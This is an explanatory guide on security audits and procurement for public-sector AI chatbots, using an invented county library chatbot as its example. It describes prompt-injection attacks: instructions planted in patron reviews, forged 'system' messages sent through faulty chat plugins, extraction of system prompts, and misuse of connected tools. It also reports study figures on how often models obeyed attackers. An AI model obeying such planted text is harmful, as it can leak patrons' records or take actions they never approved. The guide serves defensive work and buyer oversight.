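# Security audits for public-sector AI chatbots, and how to check a vendor's security claims

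## What a public chatbot consists of and how it can be attacked

A public-sector chatbot is a service on a government or library website, or in an app, that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Most recent ones rely on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token. Many public bodies buy the service from a vendor and cannot directly check the security figures the vendor provides. A security audit tests whether an outsider can make the chatbot reveal, do or say something the public body never intended.

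In an invented example, a county library runs a chatbot that handles 40,000 conversations a month. It answers questions about opening hours and lending rules and can renew loans for patrons who have logged in. The vendor reports "10,000 attack scenarios, 99.2% detected". An attack scenario is one scripted attempt to make the system misbehave, although vendors count them differently. The detection rate is the share of attack attempts in a given test set that a filter flags. What such a figure can cover depends on the components that handle a patron's message and produce the answer.

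### One question's path through the system

A patron opens the library's web page and asks the chatbot whether she can renew her books if someone else is waiting for them. The chat window comes from a plugin, a small program that the vendor supplies and the library embeds in its page. The plugin sends her question to a server, often with the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model does not store them between messages. The vendor's software then adds the system instructions, a standing text that tells the model what role to play and which subjects to refuse.

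Next the software searches the library's documents for passages about renewals. This step, called retrieval, determines which passages the model can use. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the British government's chatbot matches questions to pages by meaning, then ranks the results again to favour current and relevant documents. A guardrail may check the question, the passages or the finished answer. It is a filter or classifier that inspects what goes into or comes out of a model and flags or blocks it. The model receives the instructions, conversation, passages and question as one long text and writes a continuation.

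If the patron asks the chatbot to renew the books, the model outputs a request to a connected tool, here the library's loans system, and ordinary software carries it out. A log records the exchange. "Chatbot system" refers to all of these parts, along with the hosting and the settings.

| Part | Usual supplier | Main harms at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The library or its web contractor | Ordinary web flaws, such as running code that an attacker sent |
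| Chat plugin | The chatbot vendor | Forged conversation history |
| System instructions | The vendor's template, edited by the library | Disclosure of the text; an attacker's override |
| Document retrieval | The vendor's software, working on the library's documents | Planted instructions; personal or outdated material in answers |
| Guardrail | The vendor, the model supplier or a security firm | Missed attacks; blocked harmless questions |
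| Model | An AI company, often through a cloud host | Obedience to an attacker's text; false statements; paid capacity spent on strangers' tasks |
| Connected tools | The supplier of the loans system or another software company | Unauthorised actions; leaked patron records |
| Log | The vendor, sometimes with copies elsewhere | Leaked conversations; no trace of an attack |

Several organisations can be involved in producing a chatbot's answer, even when a public body builds the service itself. A government team maintains GOV.UK Chat, but the application gets its language models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, according to its technical manual, *Support GOV.UK Chat*. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model is Claude, which is made by the AI company Anthropic. Some libraries also build their own chatbots. *Library-Led AI* (Rodriguez, Szydlowski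 and Cai, 2025) describes how San José State University's library did so partly to become better at evaluating such systems. A library that buys a chatbot adds a vendor to the organisations involved, and may have a contract only with that vendor.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Developers have already solved a related problem in older software. Websites pass visitors' entries to databases in a command language called SQL, and attackers learned to type commands into web forms, which careless sites then executed. Parameterised queries prevent this because the developer fixes the command in advance and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models have no equivalent protection because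 they predict the next token from a single sequence, with nothing in that mechanism to separate commands from material to read. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and the model may approve a candidate whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling it to do so.

Each piece of text reaches the model with a role label. Model suppliers use training in the "instruction hierarchy" to try to teach the model to give text labelled "system" priority over text from the user, and to give the least weight to text from tools and documents. This makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text but does not rule it out. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official description of the British chatbot, states that the system "specifically requests" that the model ignore its earlier training data. That wording is accurate, because the model may not follow a system instruction.

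David C compares the model to a deputy who holds privileges and whom an outsider can talk into using them. He argues that designers should use conventional software, whose behaviour they can predict, to limit what the system can do. He also warns against any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

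### The kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a chatbot follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content that the chatbot reads. Suppose the library's catalogue lets patrons post book reviews and the retrieval software indexes the catalogue pages. An attacker can then leave instructions in a review without ever opening the chat window, and they take effect when another patron asks about the book. The planted text stays in the index until someone removes it. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, adds that attackers can also hide instructions in images and other attachments, hoping that the software handling those files has weaker defences.

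How much damage an injection does depends on what the system can reach. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the connected tools. In the invented library, the attacker could cancel reservations or see another patron's loans. Libraries have particular reason to worry about disclosure. Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026), in *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point to patrons who research immigration or book bans and trust that nobody will pass their identities and searches to outsiders such as the police. A chatbot's log can contain those searches. According to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, GOV.UK Chat's operators keep logs for 12 months and use software to keep phone numbers and bank details out of them. They also filter personal data out of the database that the chatbot uses for its answers, according to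 the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*.

An attacker who does not want the records may instead plant text that leads the chatbot to announce, in the library's name, that a branch has closed or that fines are payable at a new address. Others may want free computing. The library or its vendor pays for the text the model processes, so a stranger who gets the chatbot to write software is spending public money. Someone who floods it with requests can exhaust the budget and take the service down, an attack that *AI Insights* lists as "denial of wallet".

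Chatbots still have ordinary web flaws, and a language model can make them easier to exploit. In August 2025 researchers found they could combine prompt injection with cross-site scripting in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an outsider's code run in another person's browser. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the combination allowed the theft of session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

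A similar case at the train operator Eurostar led to a dispute over what counts as a vulnerability. The security firm Pen Test Partners reported four weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists them as a way round the guardrail, disclosure of internal information, unsafe handling of web code in answers, and a failure to verify conversation and message identifiers. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar replied that it had never connected the chatbot to customer accounts and that no data was at risk. mldangelo, in *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, accepts only the handling of web code as a real bug and regards the rest as advice on good practice. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Pen Test Partners worried the flaws would become more serious if Eurostar later added bookings or account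 access. Eurostar and Pen Test Partners both make severity depend on what the chatbot is connected to. A buyer who plans to add a loans tool next year should therefore judge the faults as if the tool were already there.

Attackers can often learn about those connections by asking the chatbot. Akamai, a web security company, put simple questions to vendor-built assistants on more than 170 public websites. Questions about what the assistant could do succeeded 85% of the time, and 54% of questions about document search got the assistant to confirm that it had the feature. Akamai has a commercial interest in the protective software it recommends based on these results, and much of what the assistants disclosed was harmless in itself. Even so, a buyer can't count on attackers not knowing how the system works.

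### What one study found in 17 chatbot plugins

The most detailed evidence on third-party website chatbots comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined 17 chatbot plugins and found traces of them on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024, including local government and university sites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. They installed each plugin on their own test site and watched the traffic between browser and server.

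Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. An attacker could therefore forge the chatbot's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight, also insert messages labelled "system", which models are trained to prioritize. None of the eight showed the website's owner any sign of the forgery in its administration pages.

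Fifteen plugins automatically collected text from the host website without separating what the owner wrote from what visitors posted. Seven of these passed that text to the model under the "system" label. To see whether live sites were exposed, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing customer reviews. In 13 cases the answers contained details from those reviews, so a hostile review could have reached the model the same way.

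The researchers also measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, in a simulated shop with 11 commercial models. In one test, the attacker tried to make a sales chatbot write computer code. With loosely worded system instructions, five OpenAI models wrote code in none of 50 attempts when the attacker could only type as a user, but in 49 of 50 when the attacker could forge a system message. When the instructions expressly prohibited coding, attacks with a forged system message succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts.

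Those five models would have scored perfectly in a test through the normal user channel, but a website that ran them behind a faulty plugin would have been almost defenceless. This is the main reason testing the model alone does not cover the system. Suppliers train and test their models on the assumption that the labels are correct, which depends on the plugin.

Strict instructions gave much less protection to connected tools. The researchers tried to make the chatbot send an attacker's link to a company's staff through a notification tool. Using ordinary user messages, they succeeded in a little under 40% of attempts across the 11 models, whether the instructions were loose or strict. The three Google Gemini models complied every time, while the OpenAI models almost never did. Rewriting the tool instructions to forbid this kind of misuse worked better, lowering attack success by 40 to 75%.

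They also found more familiar failings. Four plugins exposed the owner's system instructions in plain text. One, active on more than 130 sites, revealed the secret key the model supplier uses to bill the owner, so anyone could run up charges on the owner's account. Some live chatbots disclosed email addresses and past customer-service exchanges.

In October 2024, the researchers notified the makers of the eight plugins with unchecked histories, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin moved the history to its own server by December. Another said that some of its customers' workflows depended on editable messages, and added only a warning in the log.

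In a spot check of 200 of the websites, only 125 had a working chatbot, so there were fewer exposed services than sites. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The researchers left out large commercial products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider less prone to these faults, and a county library might well buy one of those. However, the unchecked history is a fault in the plugin, so a better model does not fix it. Pen Test Partners found a similar weakness at Eurostar, a large company.

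### A wrong answer with no attacker

Security and accuracy are separate, and a chatbot can fail at one without failing at the other. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) Libraries built their own reference chatbot, ScottAI, and launched it in July 2025. In February 2026 a user asked whether the libraries offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI wrongly answered yes, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) reports that the system had retrieved a 2019 news article and presented its contents as current. Nobody had planted the article or tampered with the question, so a guardrail looking for attacks would have had nothing to flag.

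The remedies differ too. The developer connected ScottAI to live library systems, including the catalogue, and librarians now test it with questions from their own subjects. The new connections should make answers more current, but a security tester has to examine each one.

The same caution applies to published figures. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat was 90% accurate in its final testing. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reported that, soon after launch, the chatbot told a tax expert that the tax-free childcare scheme has no upper income limit. People actually lose their eligibility at £100,000. The 90% score doesn't measure resistance to attack, and the library vendor's 99.2% doesn't measure whether the opening hours are right.

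### Test, red teaming, audit, certification, authorisation

Vendors and officials use these five words loosely.

- A test is a trial of a system on chosen inputs, with a record of what happened.
- Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker.
- An independent audit is an assessment against stated criteria by a party with no stake in the result, ending in a signed opinion.
- Certification is a certifying body's statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, within a scope that the certificate sets out.
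- Authorisation is a named official's written decision to let a system operate and to accept its residual risk, the risk left after fixes.

How much of this a chatbot needs depends on what it can access and whom it could harm. The library vendor reports a test, apparently a form of red teaming, that it ran on its own product. The 99.2% is the share of scenarios that the guardrail flagged. The library cannot tell from that figure whether the vendor sent the 10,000 scenarios through the plugin on the web page or straight to the guardrail, or whether any of them were placed in a patron's review while the loans tool was switched on.

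## Deciding how much scrutiny is due and which rules apply

A library needs money and staff time to find out what the vendor's 99.2% covers. How much it should spend depends on the harm the chatbot could do and on the rules that apply to the library. Governments wrote most of those rules for AI that makes decisions about people, and few of them apply to a county, so it makes sense to start with the harm.

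TAIRC, which researches how to evaluate and document AI, argues in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that the evidence a buyer needs should be proportionate to how the system will be used. It says a tool for summarising public reports needs less testing than one that affects somebody's benefits, but that even for a low-risk use, a buyer shouldn't skip a whole class of evidence, such as proof of which system the vendor tested.

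### Four questions

The buyer asks what data the chatbot can reach, what it can do, who relies on its answers, and what happens if it fails. The buyer grades the risk on each question as low, medium or high, and the highest grade determines how much evidence is needed. Averaging the grades would obscure a single high risk among three low ones, even though an attacker would exploit the high one.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
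|---|---|---|---|
| What data can it reach? | Pages the buyer wrote and published | Text that strangers can edit, or one person's records after login, where ordinary software enforces the limit | Many people's records, where only the model's instructions hold it back |
| What can it do? | Answer in text | Take actions that staff can undo | Move money, or take actions that nobody can undo |
| Who relies on its answers? | People who lose little if an answer is wrong | People who may miss a deadline or pay a small charge | People who could lose a benefit, a right or a large sum |
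| What happens if it fails? | Inconvenience that staff notice quickly | Exposure or error affecting individuals, which staff can trace | Harm to many people, or harm that goes unnoticed for weeks |

Buyers should answer the data question according to what the chatbot's login to the other system can open. This is the question they most often get wrong, because they consider only what the chatbot is supposed to show. For example, a vendor may connect the chatbot to the loans system with an account that can read every borrower's record, then instruct the model to look only at the record of the patron in the conversation. The model may not follow that instruction, so the buyer should grade the chatbot as able to reach every record.

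The US Department of Energy sorts its purchases in a similar way. Under its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), staff rate each planned AI purchase as low, moderate or high impact. The lower two ratings involve less paperwork. A high-impact purchase needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, a legal review and approval from its cybersecurity staff before the contract is awarded.

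### Three versions of the library chatbot

Version A answers questions from public pages that the library wrote itself. All four of its grades are low if the library meets two conditions. The library must keep text written by outsiders, such as patrons' book reviews, out of the material the chatbot reads, so that nobody can plant instructions there. It must also keep the log only for a short time and store it separately from patrons' accounts, because the log can contain sensitive questions. If either condition fails, version A needs the same evidence as version B.

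Version B also reads borrowers' accounts, so a patron can ask which books she has and when they are due. The risk is medium if the loans system itself restricts each session to the account of the patron who logged in, and high if only the system instructions do that.

Version C renews loans and takes payments. Renewals alone would keep it at medium because staff can reverse them, but payments make it high.

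The library's chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month, so even rare faults would happen regularly. If one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be four cases a month. In version A, four patrons might make a wasted trip. In version B, strangers might see four people's borrowing records. In version C, four patrons might pay for something they never agreed to.

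The library's current chatbot renews loans but takes no money, so it belongs with version B. The tests should include the renewal tool. If the county expects to add payments during the contract, it should ask for version C's evidence now. Otherwise it may find out after signing that the vendor won't allow the necessary tests.

The table below lists the minimum evidence needed before launch. These minimums are this reference's own proposal, and no law or standard prescribes them. An acceptance test is one the buyer runs on material the vendor has not seen, with a pass mark set in advance.

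| Evidence | A: public pages | B: reads accounts | C: renews loans and takes payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Dated list of the model, plugin, documents, filters and suppliers | The same, plus every account field the chatbot can read | The same, plus every action it can take and the software that limits each one |
| Vendor's test report | Types of attack scenario, version tested, failures | The same, with test accounts connected | The same, with the loans and payment tools switched on |
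| Library's acceptance test | A short test with attacks and harmless questions | Adds attempts to read another test patron's record | Adds attempts to renew, cancel or pay without the patron's consent |
| Check by someone other than the vendor | County IT staff examine the plugin | An outside tester examines logins and account access | An independent audit covers the whole chatbot system |
| Personal data | Rules on who can read the log and for how long | A written privacy assessment | The same, plus proof that card numbers stay out of the conversation and the log |
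| Faults | Vendor fixes serious faults | Vendor fixes them and the library retests | Vendor fixes them and the auditor retests |
| Decision to launch | Library director | Library director, with advice from the county's privacy officer | Named county official, who accepts the residual risk in writing |

Version A still needs its plugin checked because Kaya and colleagues found plugins that let an attacker forge the conversation history, no matter what data the chatbot could read. Version B needs an outside tester because nobody can make a borrowing record private again after a stranger has seen it, and the vendor has a commercial interest in reporting that access is secure.

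A library that finds version C's list too expensive can have the chatbot link patrons to the library's existing payment page, so that the chatbot never handles card details or moves money. That brings it back to medium and keeps it outside PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which organisations that accept cards must meet under their payment contracts.

TAIRC proposes that the evidence is sufficient if a qualified reviewer who did not depend on the vendor's sales presentation can reconstruct the decision from the written record. If the answer to an important question exists only in someone's memory of a meeting, the file is incomplete. By that standard, the library's file should begin with a page of its own stating what the chatbot is for, whom it may affect and what it must never do.

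### Law, binding policy and guidance

Some of the rules that apply to a chatbot are more binding than others. A law binds the people and organisations it covers, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Binding policy is an instruction from a government to its own departments. An official who ignores it answers to superiors, but a member of the public usually can't sue over it. Guidance and technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, which is why buyers write standards into their contracts.

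TAIRC points out that US federal requirements do not automatically govern state, local, tribal or foreign public bodies. Those bodies must follow their own rules on procurement, privacy, accessibility and public records. A county can easily misjudge this because federal documents are the most detailed and vendors like to cite them. A county library can still copy a federal requirement it finds useful.

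### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal policy on buying and using AI through numbered memoranda. The memorandum on using AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), applies its strictest requirements only to "high-impact" uses. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, that category merged two Biden-administration categories, one for AI that affects people's rights and one for AI that affects their safety.

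A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as someone's civil rights, privacy, health or access to government services. It can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including AI that controls people's ability to apply for critical federal services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing.

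Before launching a high-impact use, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. If the vendor refuses access to the model or its code, OMB requires the agency to test in another way, such as by sending questions to the service and recording its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. A county library can use the same methods, although sharing test data lets the vendor study the test.

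Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. This review is weaker than an independent audit because the reviewer works for the agency. It also covers the whole impact assessment, of which security may be a small part.

Agencies can also avoid some of these requirements. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, although the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. Any buyer that starts with a pilot should set an end date in advance, because the pilot will be hard to switch off once patrons depend on it.

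Version B shows why a buyer shouldn't use the federal category as its only guide to security. A chatbot that tells patrons when their books are due makes no important decisions about them, so it would probably not count as "high-impact". It could still leak the borrowing history of everyone in the county. The definition concerns decisions and actions based on the AI's output, but an attacker may only want the data behind it. OMB also limits M-25-21 to the parts of a system that use AI and leaves general information security to other federal policies. A fault in a chat plugin could easily fall under those policies.

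OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers AI purchases, not only those for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the products vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable". When an agency tests a product independently, it must choose the data, which should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor. When the vendor runs the tests, the agency must ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. The two numbers the library's vendor has supplied so far would not meet that standard.

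M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. A chatbot would rarely qualify for that exception, because AI is its main purpose.

Under M-25-22, an AI system that operates as a federal information system also needs an "authorization to operate" under federal information security rules before deployment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the security controls behind those authorizations, calls for independent assessors on systems of moderate or high impact. This is the closest federal rules come to requiring an independent security audit of a chatbot. However, the assessor may work elsewhere in the same agency, and an assessment of logins, networks and backups may include little or no testing for prompt injection. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services, involves a separate assessment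 of the hosting.

Vendors are likely to mention OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, because it requires disclosures about language models. Agencies must ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, system or data
- materials that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report bad answers

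None of these is a security test, although a card may describe known risks and what the developer did about them. OMB wrote M-26-04 to implement an executive order against ideological bias in AI. It mentions red teaming only as an optional topic for further questions, and only to find biased answers. A vendor could therefore provide everything on the list without having tested whether an outsider can read patrons' records.

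Agencies may ask for more information about a chatbot that serves the public. One optional item that would be useful to the library is a list of the filters, instructions and other controls added by a vendor that did not develop the model. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An earlier OMB memorandum, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, required evidence about attacks more directly. The Biden administration issued it in September 2024. For some purchases of generative AI, agencies had to require documentation of the vendor's testing, its red-teaming results, any relevant third-party red teaming, and the steps taken to fix the problems. The documentation had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand how the vendor reached its conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce them.

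M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 in April 2025 and does not include that requirement. The requirement probably would not have covered a chatbot like the library's anyway, because it applied to general-purpose AI for use across an organisation and excluded products bought for a specific, narrow task. A buyer can still copy the wording into its own tender, but a vendor who calls it a current federal rule is wrong.

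M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, also weakened agencies' right to share what they learn. Under M-24-18, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product and what it found. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure of the vendor's testing methods and results. A vendor may therefore be able to stop a federal agency from warning a county that is considering the same chatbot.

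Individual agencies can go further. The Department of Energy requires tests for security vulnerabilities before an AI system goes into operation, whatever its impact grade, and expects contractors to protect against "adversarial manipulation". Its letter does not say that the tester must be independent. The Federation of American Scientists finds that M-25-21 gives agencies more discretion than the policy it replaced and that this makes consistent implementation harder. So "approved for federal use" could mean different amounts of testing, and the library should ask which agency approved the product, for what purpose and on what evidence.

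### California and Texas

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026. The governor's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), promised that companies would have to meet "rigorous privacy and security standards". The order itself gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. According to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI*, vendors might have to explain how they prevent illegal content, reduce harmful bias and protect civil rights, a list that does not include resistance to prompt injection.

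The order's legal force is also limited. DLA Piper (2026) notes that it is addressed to state agencies and creates no rights enforceable in court. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that it does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) says the certification model relies on vendors certifying themselves. The firm also expects California's market power to spread its standards to other states. If so, buyers elsewhere will see more vendor statements, which they will still have to check.

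The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a law signed in September 2026 that creates a system for certifying "independent verification organizations" to review AI for safety risks and sets standards of independence and integrity for AI auditors. This could make it easier for a library to find a credible auditor, but the order's description of the law doesn't mention any requirement for public buyers to hire one. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, so Californian buyers should check the current rules before they issue a tender.

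Texas has an enforceable law, but it requires much less. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a government agency must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. A notice above the chat window could meet this duty, but patrons could not learn from it whether their records are safe.

### The United Kingdom

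In May 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the British government had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-team testing requirements when public bodies buy AI. The minister's reply of 11 June, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described several other measures but did not report such an assessment or announce a requirement.

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The British government helped to write it, and it is based on a British code of practice from 2025. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under the British code, operators "shall" test an AI system before deployment, which is a requirement, but only "should" use independent security testers, which is a recommendation. A vendor could therefore claim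 to follow the code even if only its own staff had tested the product.

The minister also pointed to GovAssure, in which independent assessors examine government systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. But GovAssure covers the government's "most critical systems", which are unlikely to include a library chatbot. The independent red teaming the minister mentioned was also limited to critical government assets.

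For other purchases, the government is considering "more proportionate assurance models" based on how critical a supplier is. That could help small buyers, but a small chatbot company may be unimportant to the government as a whole and still be able to read every borrower's account in a county. Using the four questions would avoid this problem because they base scrutiny on what the chatbot can access and do, regardless of the supplier's size.

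### The European Union

The EU's AI Act legally binds private companies as well as public bodies. For an ordinary public chatbot, its main requirement is transparency. The chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. All three versions of the library chatbot would probably count as ordinary, since the Act does not treat renewing a book as a high-risk use. Data protection law applies separately to the personal data in versions B and C.

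A chatbot becomes high-risk if, for example, a public authority uses it to assess whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. The provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, enable human oversight and reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Cybersecurity here includes protection against manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. A public body that deploys such a system must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

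According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, most providers of systems for the listed uses will check their own compliance. The Act requires an outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems, so a public buyer should read "conforms to the AI Act" as the provider's own statement unless the provider can name an outside assessor.

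### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI. The law encourages, but does not require, providers of high-impact AI to obtain outside verification or certification. Public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have it, which gives vendors a commercial reason to seek it. Buyers can also use South Korea's red-teaming guide when they commission an audit.

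Canada requires outside review of some government systems, but for a different purpose. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making is binding policy for federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels. For systems at level two or above, the department must have an expert review the system and must publish a summary of the review. The expert may come from another government body, a university or a contractor. A chatbot that only explains library rules would fall outside the directive because it makes no administrative decisions.

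### Where the rules stop short of an audit

| Rule | Kind | Who must follow it | Closest it comes to an independent security audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, M-25-21 | Binding policy | US federal agencies | Review by an uninvolved colleague, for high-impact uses |
| OMB, M-25-22 | Binding policy | US federal agencies | Authorization to operate, sometimes with an independent assessor |
| OMB, M-26-04 | Binding policy | US federal agencies | Nothing |
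| California, N-5-26 | Binding policy | State agencies | Vendors' own statements |
| Texas AI law | Law | Government agencies in Texas, for the disclosure duty | Nothing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Independent testers recommended in the code it grew from |
| GovAssure | Government assurance scheme | UK bodies with the most critical systems | Independent assessment of those systems |
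| EU AI Act | Law | Providers and deployers | Outside assessment of certain biometric systems |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law | AI companies; public bodies when they buy | Priority for certified high-impact products |
| Canada's directive | Binding policy | Federal departments | Expert review of decision systems |

None of these rules requires a county library to commission an independent security audit of an ordinary chatbot. A vendor can comply with every rule that applies to it and still have only its own test results to show the library. If the library wants an audit, it has to ask for one in the contract.

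### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument against making audits compulsory is that they would burden small public bodies. A town library may have no security staff and a chatbot budget smaller than an auditor's fee. It might drop a useful service, or choose a large vendor only because that vendor already has the paperwork. Even federal agencies, TAIRC notes, report changing policy, tight budgets and insufficient technical resources as obstacles to adopting generative AI. A compulsory audit could also become a formality. Independence removes one conflict of interest, as TAIRC points out, but an independent tester can still choose the wrong test.

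This is a good argument against auditing every chatbot. An audit of version A would probably cost more than the harm it prevented. The argument is much weaker for version C, where a fault could take money from patrons who never agreed to the risk. A small library can have as much access to its patrons' accounts as a large one.

TAIRC allows small agencies to use cheaper methods but still requires evidence. They can reuse government resources, share evaluations, run a controlled pilot, limit what the system does or require the vendor to support their tests. Sharing evaluations works particularly well for chatbots because many public bodies use the same product. For example, one good examination of each faulty plugin that Kaya and colleagues identified could have warned every website owner who used it. Each library would still have to test its own documents, settings and connected tools, but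 that is a much smaller job.

Public bodies are unlikely to share the work unless somebody organises it. TAIRC cites an April 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government. The office examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that the agencies did not systematically collect lessons from them. Officials said their policies did not require it. A state library agency or a consortium of counties could commission one audit of a widely used chatbot and split the cost, if each member's contract allows it to share the results.

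## Writing security requirements into the tender and contract

A buyer has the most influence before it signs, while vendors are still competing. Afterwards it can insist only on what the contract contains. Suppose a county library discovers in the second month that its chatbot lets patrons see each other's loans. If the contract gives the library no right to test the chatbot, see test results or demand a fix, the vendor can refuse these requests or charge extra for them. The library could switch the chatbot off, but it might have to keep paying for it. A buyer should settle these rights before it studies the vendor's evidence.

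The library should attach its security clauses to the tender, the document that invites bids, and ask each bidder to accept every clause or propose other wording. It can then compare the bidders' refusals as well as their prices. Each bid should also restate the vendor's security figures, with the product version and test date, and the contract should include all of these details. Many standard contracts exclude a salesperson's earlier claims, so a figure such as "99.2% detected" on a slide may not bind the vendor.

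### What federal buyers found hard

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened when agencies left such terms out. GAO interviewed officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole federal government. It also read 44 contracts and agreements for the 13 purchases it reviewed, which came from all these agencies except Commerce.

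Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined, universal tests exist yet because AI services vary so much. All five agencies also found it hard to establish who owned the data and intellectual property.

Two purchases by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) illustrate these problems. FEMA used one system to assess disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the data rights to do so. It bought the other, a tool that helped write disaster plans, through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

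The Defense Department's image-analysis programme, Maven, began without well-defined requirements, and officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now setting performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. Veterans Affairs officials found their department's standard security wording inadequate and said that government-wide wording would help. At GSA, a vendor of building-maintenance software added a chatbot that nobody had specified. A library's catalogue supplier could likewise add one to an existing subscription.

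These purchases show that a missing right is hard to obtain later, even for a federal agency. GAO chose them for their variety, so they can't measure how common these problems are.

### GSA's three attempts at a clause

GSA has since written its own contract clause for large language models. It published three versions in 2026, and the differences between them show which terms vendors tried to narrow. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, asked for comments on a second in June, and issued the final clause on 28 September.

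The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation" from its regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that this makes the clause policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

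### Testing, audit access and publication

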